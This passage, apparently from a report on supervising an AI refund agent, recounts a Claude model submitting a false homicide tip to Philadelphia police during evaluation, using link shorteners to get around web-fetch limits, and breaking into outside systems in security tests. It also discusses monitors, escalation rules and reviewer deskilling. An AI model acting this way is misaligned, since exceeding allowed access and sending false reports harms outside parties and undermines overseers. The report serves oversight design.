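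Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says this and other incidents had "minimal real-world impact". The police site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

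Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, while Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then and called the delay "unacceptable".

The simplest way to prevent the incident would have been to hold every form addressed to an outside site until a person approved it. Checking only the address that the model typed might not be enough, because Anthropic also found Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. The check should be based on where the data actually goes.

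A monitor designed for a different problem could have missed the tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. The Philadelphia task included using live web pages, so the classifier might not have flagged anything.

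Staff could have found the tip the next morning by reading a daily list of the outside sites that had received data. The list might be long, so entries for police, health and emergency services should come first. Random checks would have been much less useful, because staff who read a random 5% of the test runs would have had a 95% chance of missing this one.

Searching the logs later is also slow and can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set in August, seven months after it happened.

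The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The search was thorough, but an alert on the day of each incident would have served the affected organisations better.

Anthropic says it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. Better detection wouldn't have shortened the last nine or ten days of the delay, but a rule to warn the affected organisation within a day, and send the technical findings later, would have avoided most of them.

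Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It has also built tools that blocked all the reported cases in testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This is encouraging, but the tests used known cases, and the original instructions hadn't anticipated an action like the tip. The retailer should therefore have an alert for anything the agent does for the first time, such as writing to an address that isn't on the order.

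### When to tighten the checks again

Test results describe the agent, policy and requests that the retailer had at the time. After a change to any of them, some of the evidence no longer applies, and the affected cases should go back a stage until there is new evidence.

| What has changed | What the retailer should do at once | What permits looser checks again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the old one | Repeat the offline tests and run the new model beside the current one | The same evidence as at the first launch, because the old model's clean cases don't count |
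| A policy | Correct the test answers it affects, and have a person approve the cases it covers | Enough correct decisions under the new policy, including cases close to the limit |
| The mix of requests | Have a person approve the new kind of request | A separate test sample for that kind |
| A serious incident | Stop the action involved and search for similar cases | A fix for the cause, a new test case based on the incident, and a clean run of tests |

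The policy change shows how long this can take. The retailer gets about 20 late returns a day, so after cutting the return period to 14 days, it would need 15 days to collect 300 of them. During that time, a person would approve any payment for a late return. These approvals would cost up to €60 a day, far less than the €522 that the old page could cost.

Changes in requests are harder to notice because nobody announces them. The retailer can track simple measures, such as the share of requests without a delivery record and the number of errors in its daily sample. At the usual 2% error rate, a sample of 50 will contain four or more errors on about one day in 56, so four errors is a reasonable threshold for starting an investigation.

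If the error rate tripled to 6%, the sample would reach four errors on about one day in three, assuming the checkers catch every error. The alarm would come after about three days on average, and by then the extra errors would have cost roughly €10,000. Detecting a sudden change requires a faster signal, such as an hourly limit on the total amount refunded.

Tightening the checks should be easier than loosening them. Any shift manager should be able to restore the approval gate immediately, without proving that something is wrong. Removing it should require the evidence in writing and the agreement of someone whose bonus doesn't depend on faster refunds. Otherwise, people are likely to loosen the checks during a busy week, just when the mix of requests has changed.

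### Do reviewers lose the skill to judge?

Going back to closer checks works only if the retailer still has people who can decide refunds well. The best-known measurement of skill loss after the introduction of AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four clinics in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during the examination. The study included only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

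Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They had probably come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully when it was absent.

The study doesn't prove this. It compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use the software, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The clinics also performed more colonoscopies after the change, so tiredness could account for some of the drop. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts or practice reverses it.

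Searching a moving image for growths is also quite different from comparing a delivery date with a policy. However, these doctors still carried out every examination themselves, and a refund reviewer who only approves or rejects proposals gets less practice than they did. The risk to the retailer is plausible enough to be worth measuring, though there is no good estimate of its size.

The retailer could have employees decide 20 requests a day from the original records, without seeing the agent's answer. At eight minutes each, this would cost €120 a day. Ten of the requests could be random and replace ten of the 50 daily sample checks, saving €30. The other ten should be difficult, because deciding routine €30 refunds wouldn't prepare employees for a disputed €600 one.

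The main argument against this is that employees may be less accurate than the agent, so some customers would get worse decisions for the sake of staff training. The retailer can largely avoid that by comparing the employee's answer with the agent's before paying and sending disagreements to a second employee. The comparison also records how accurately employees decide without help. If four employees each decide five cases a day, they complete 100 a week, and the retailer would notice within a month if errors rose from three a week to nine.

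Nobody has established how many cases a person needs to handle to stay competent, so 20 a day is a guess that the retailer should adjust as results come in. The retailer also needs a plan in case it has to switch the agent off. At eight minutes each, 1,000 requests a day would take about 133 hours of work, and four practised employees could handle 240 of them. For the other 760, the retailer could, for example, train shop staff to decide small refunds and tell customers to expect a delay.
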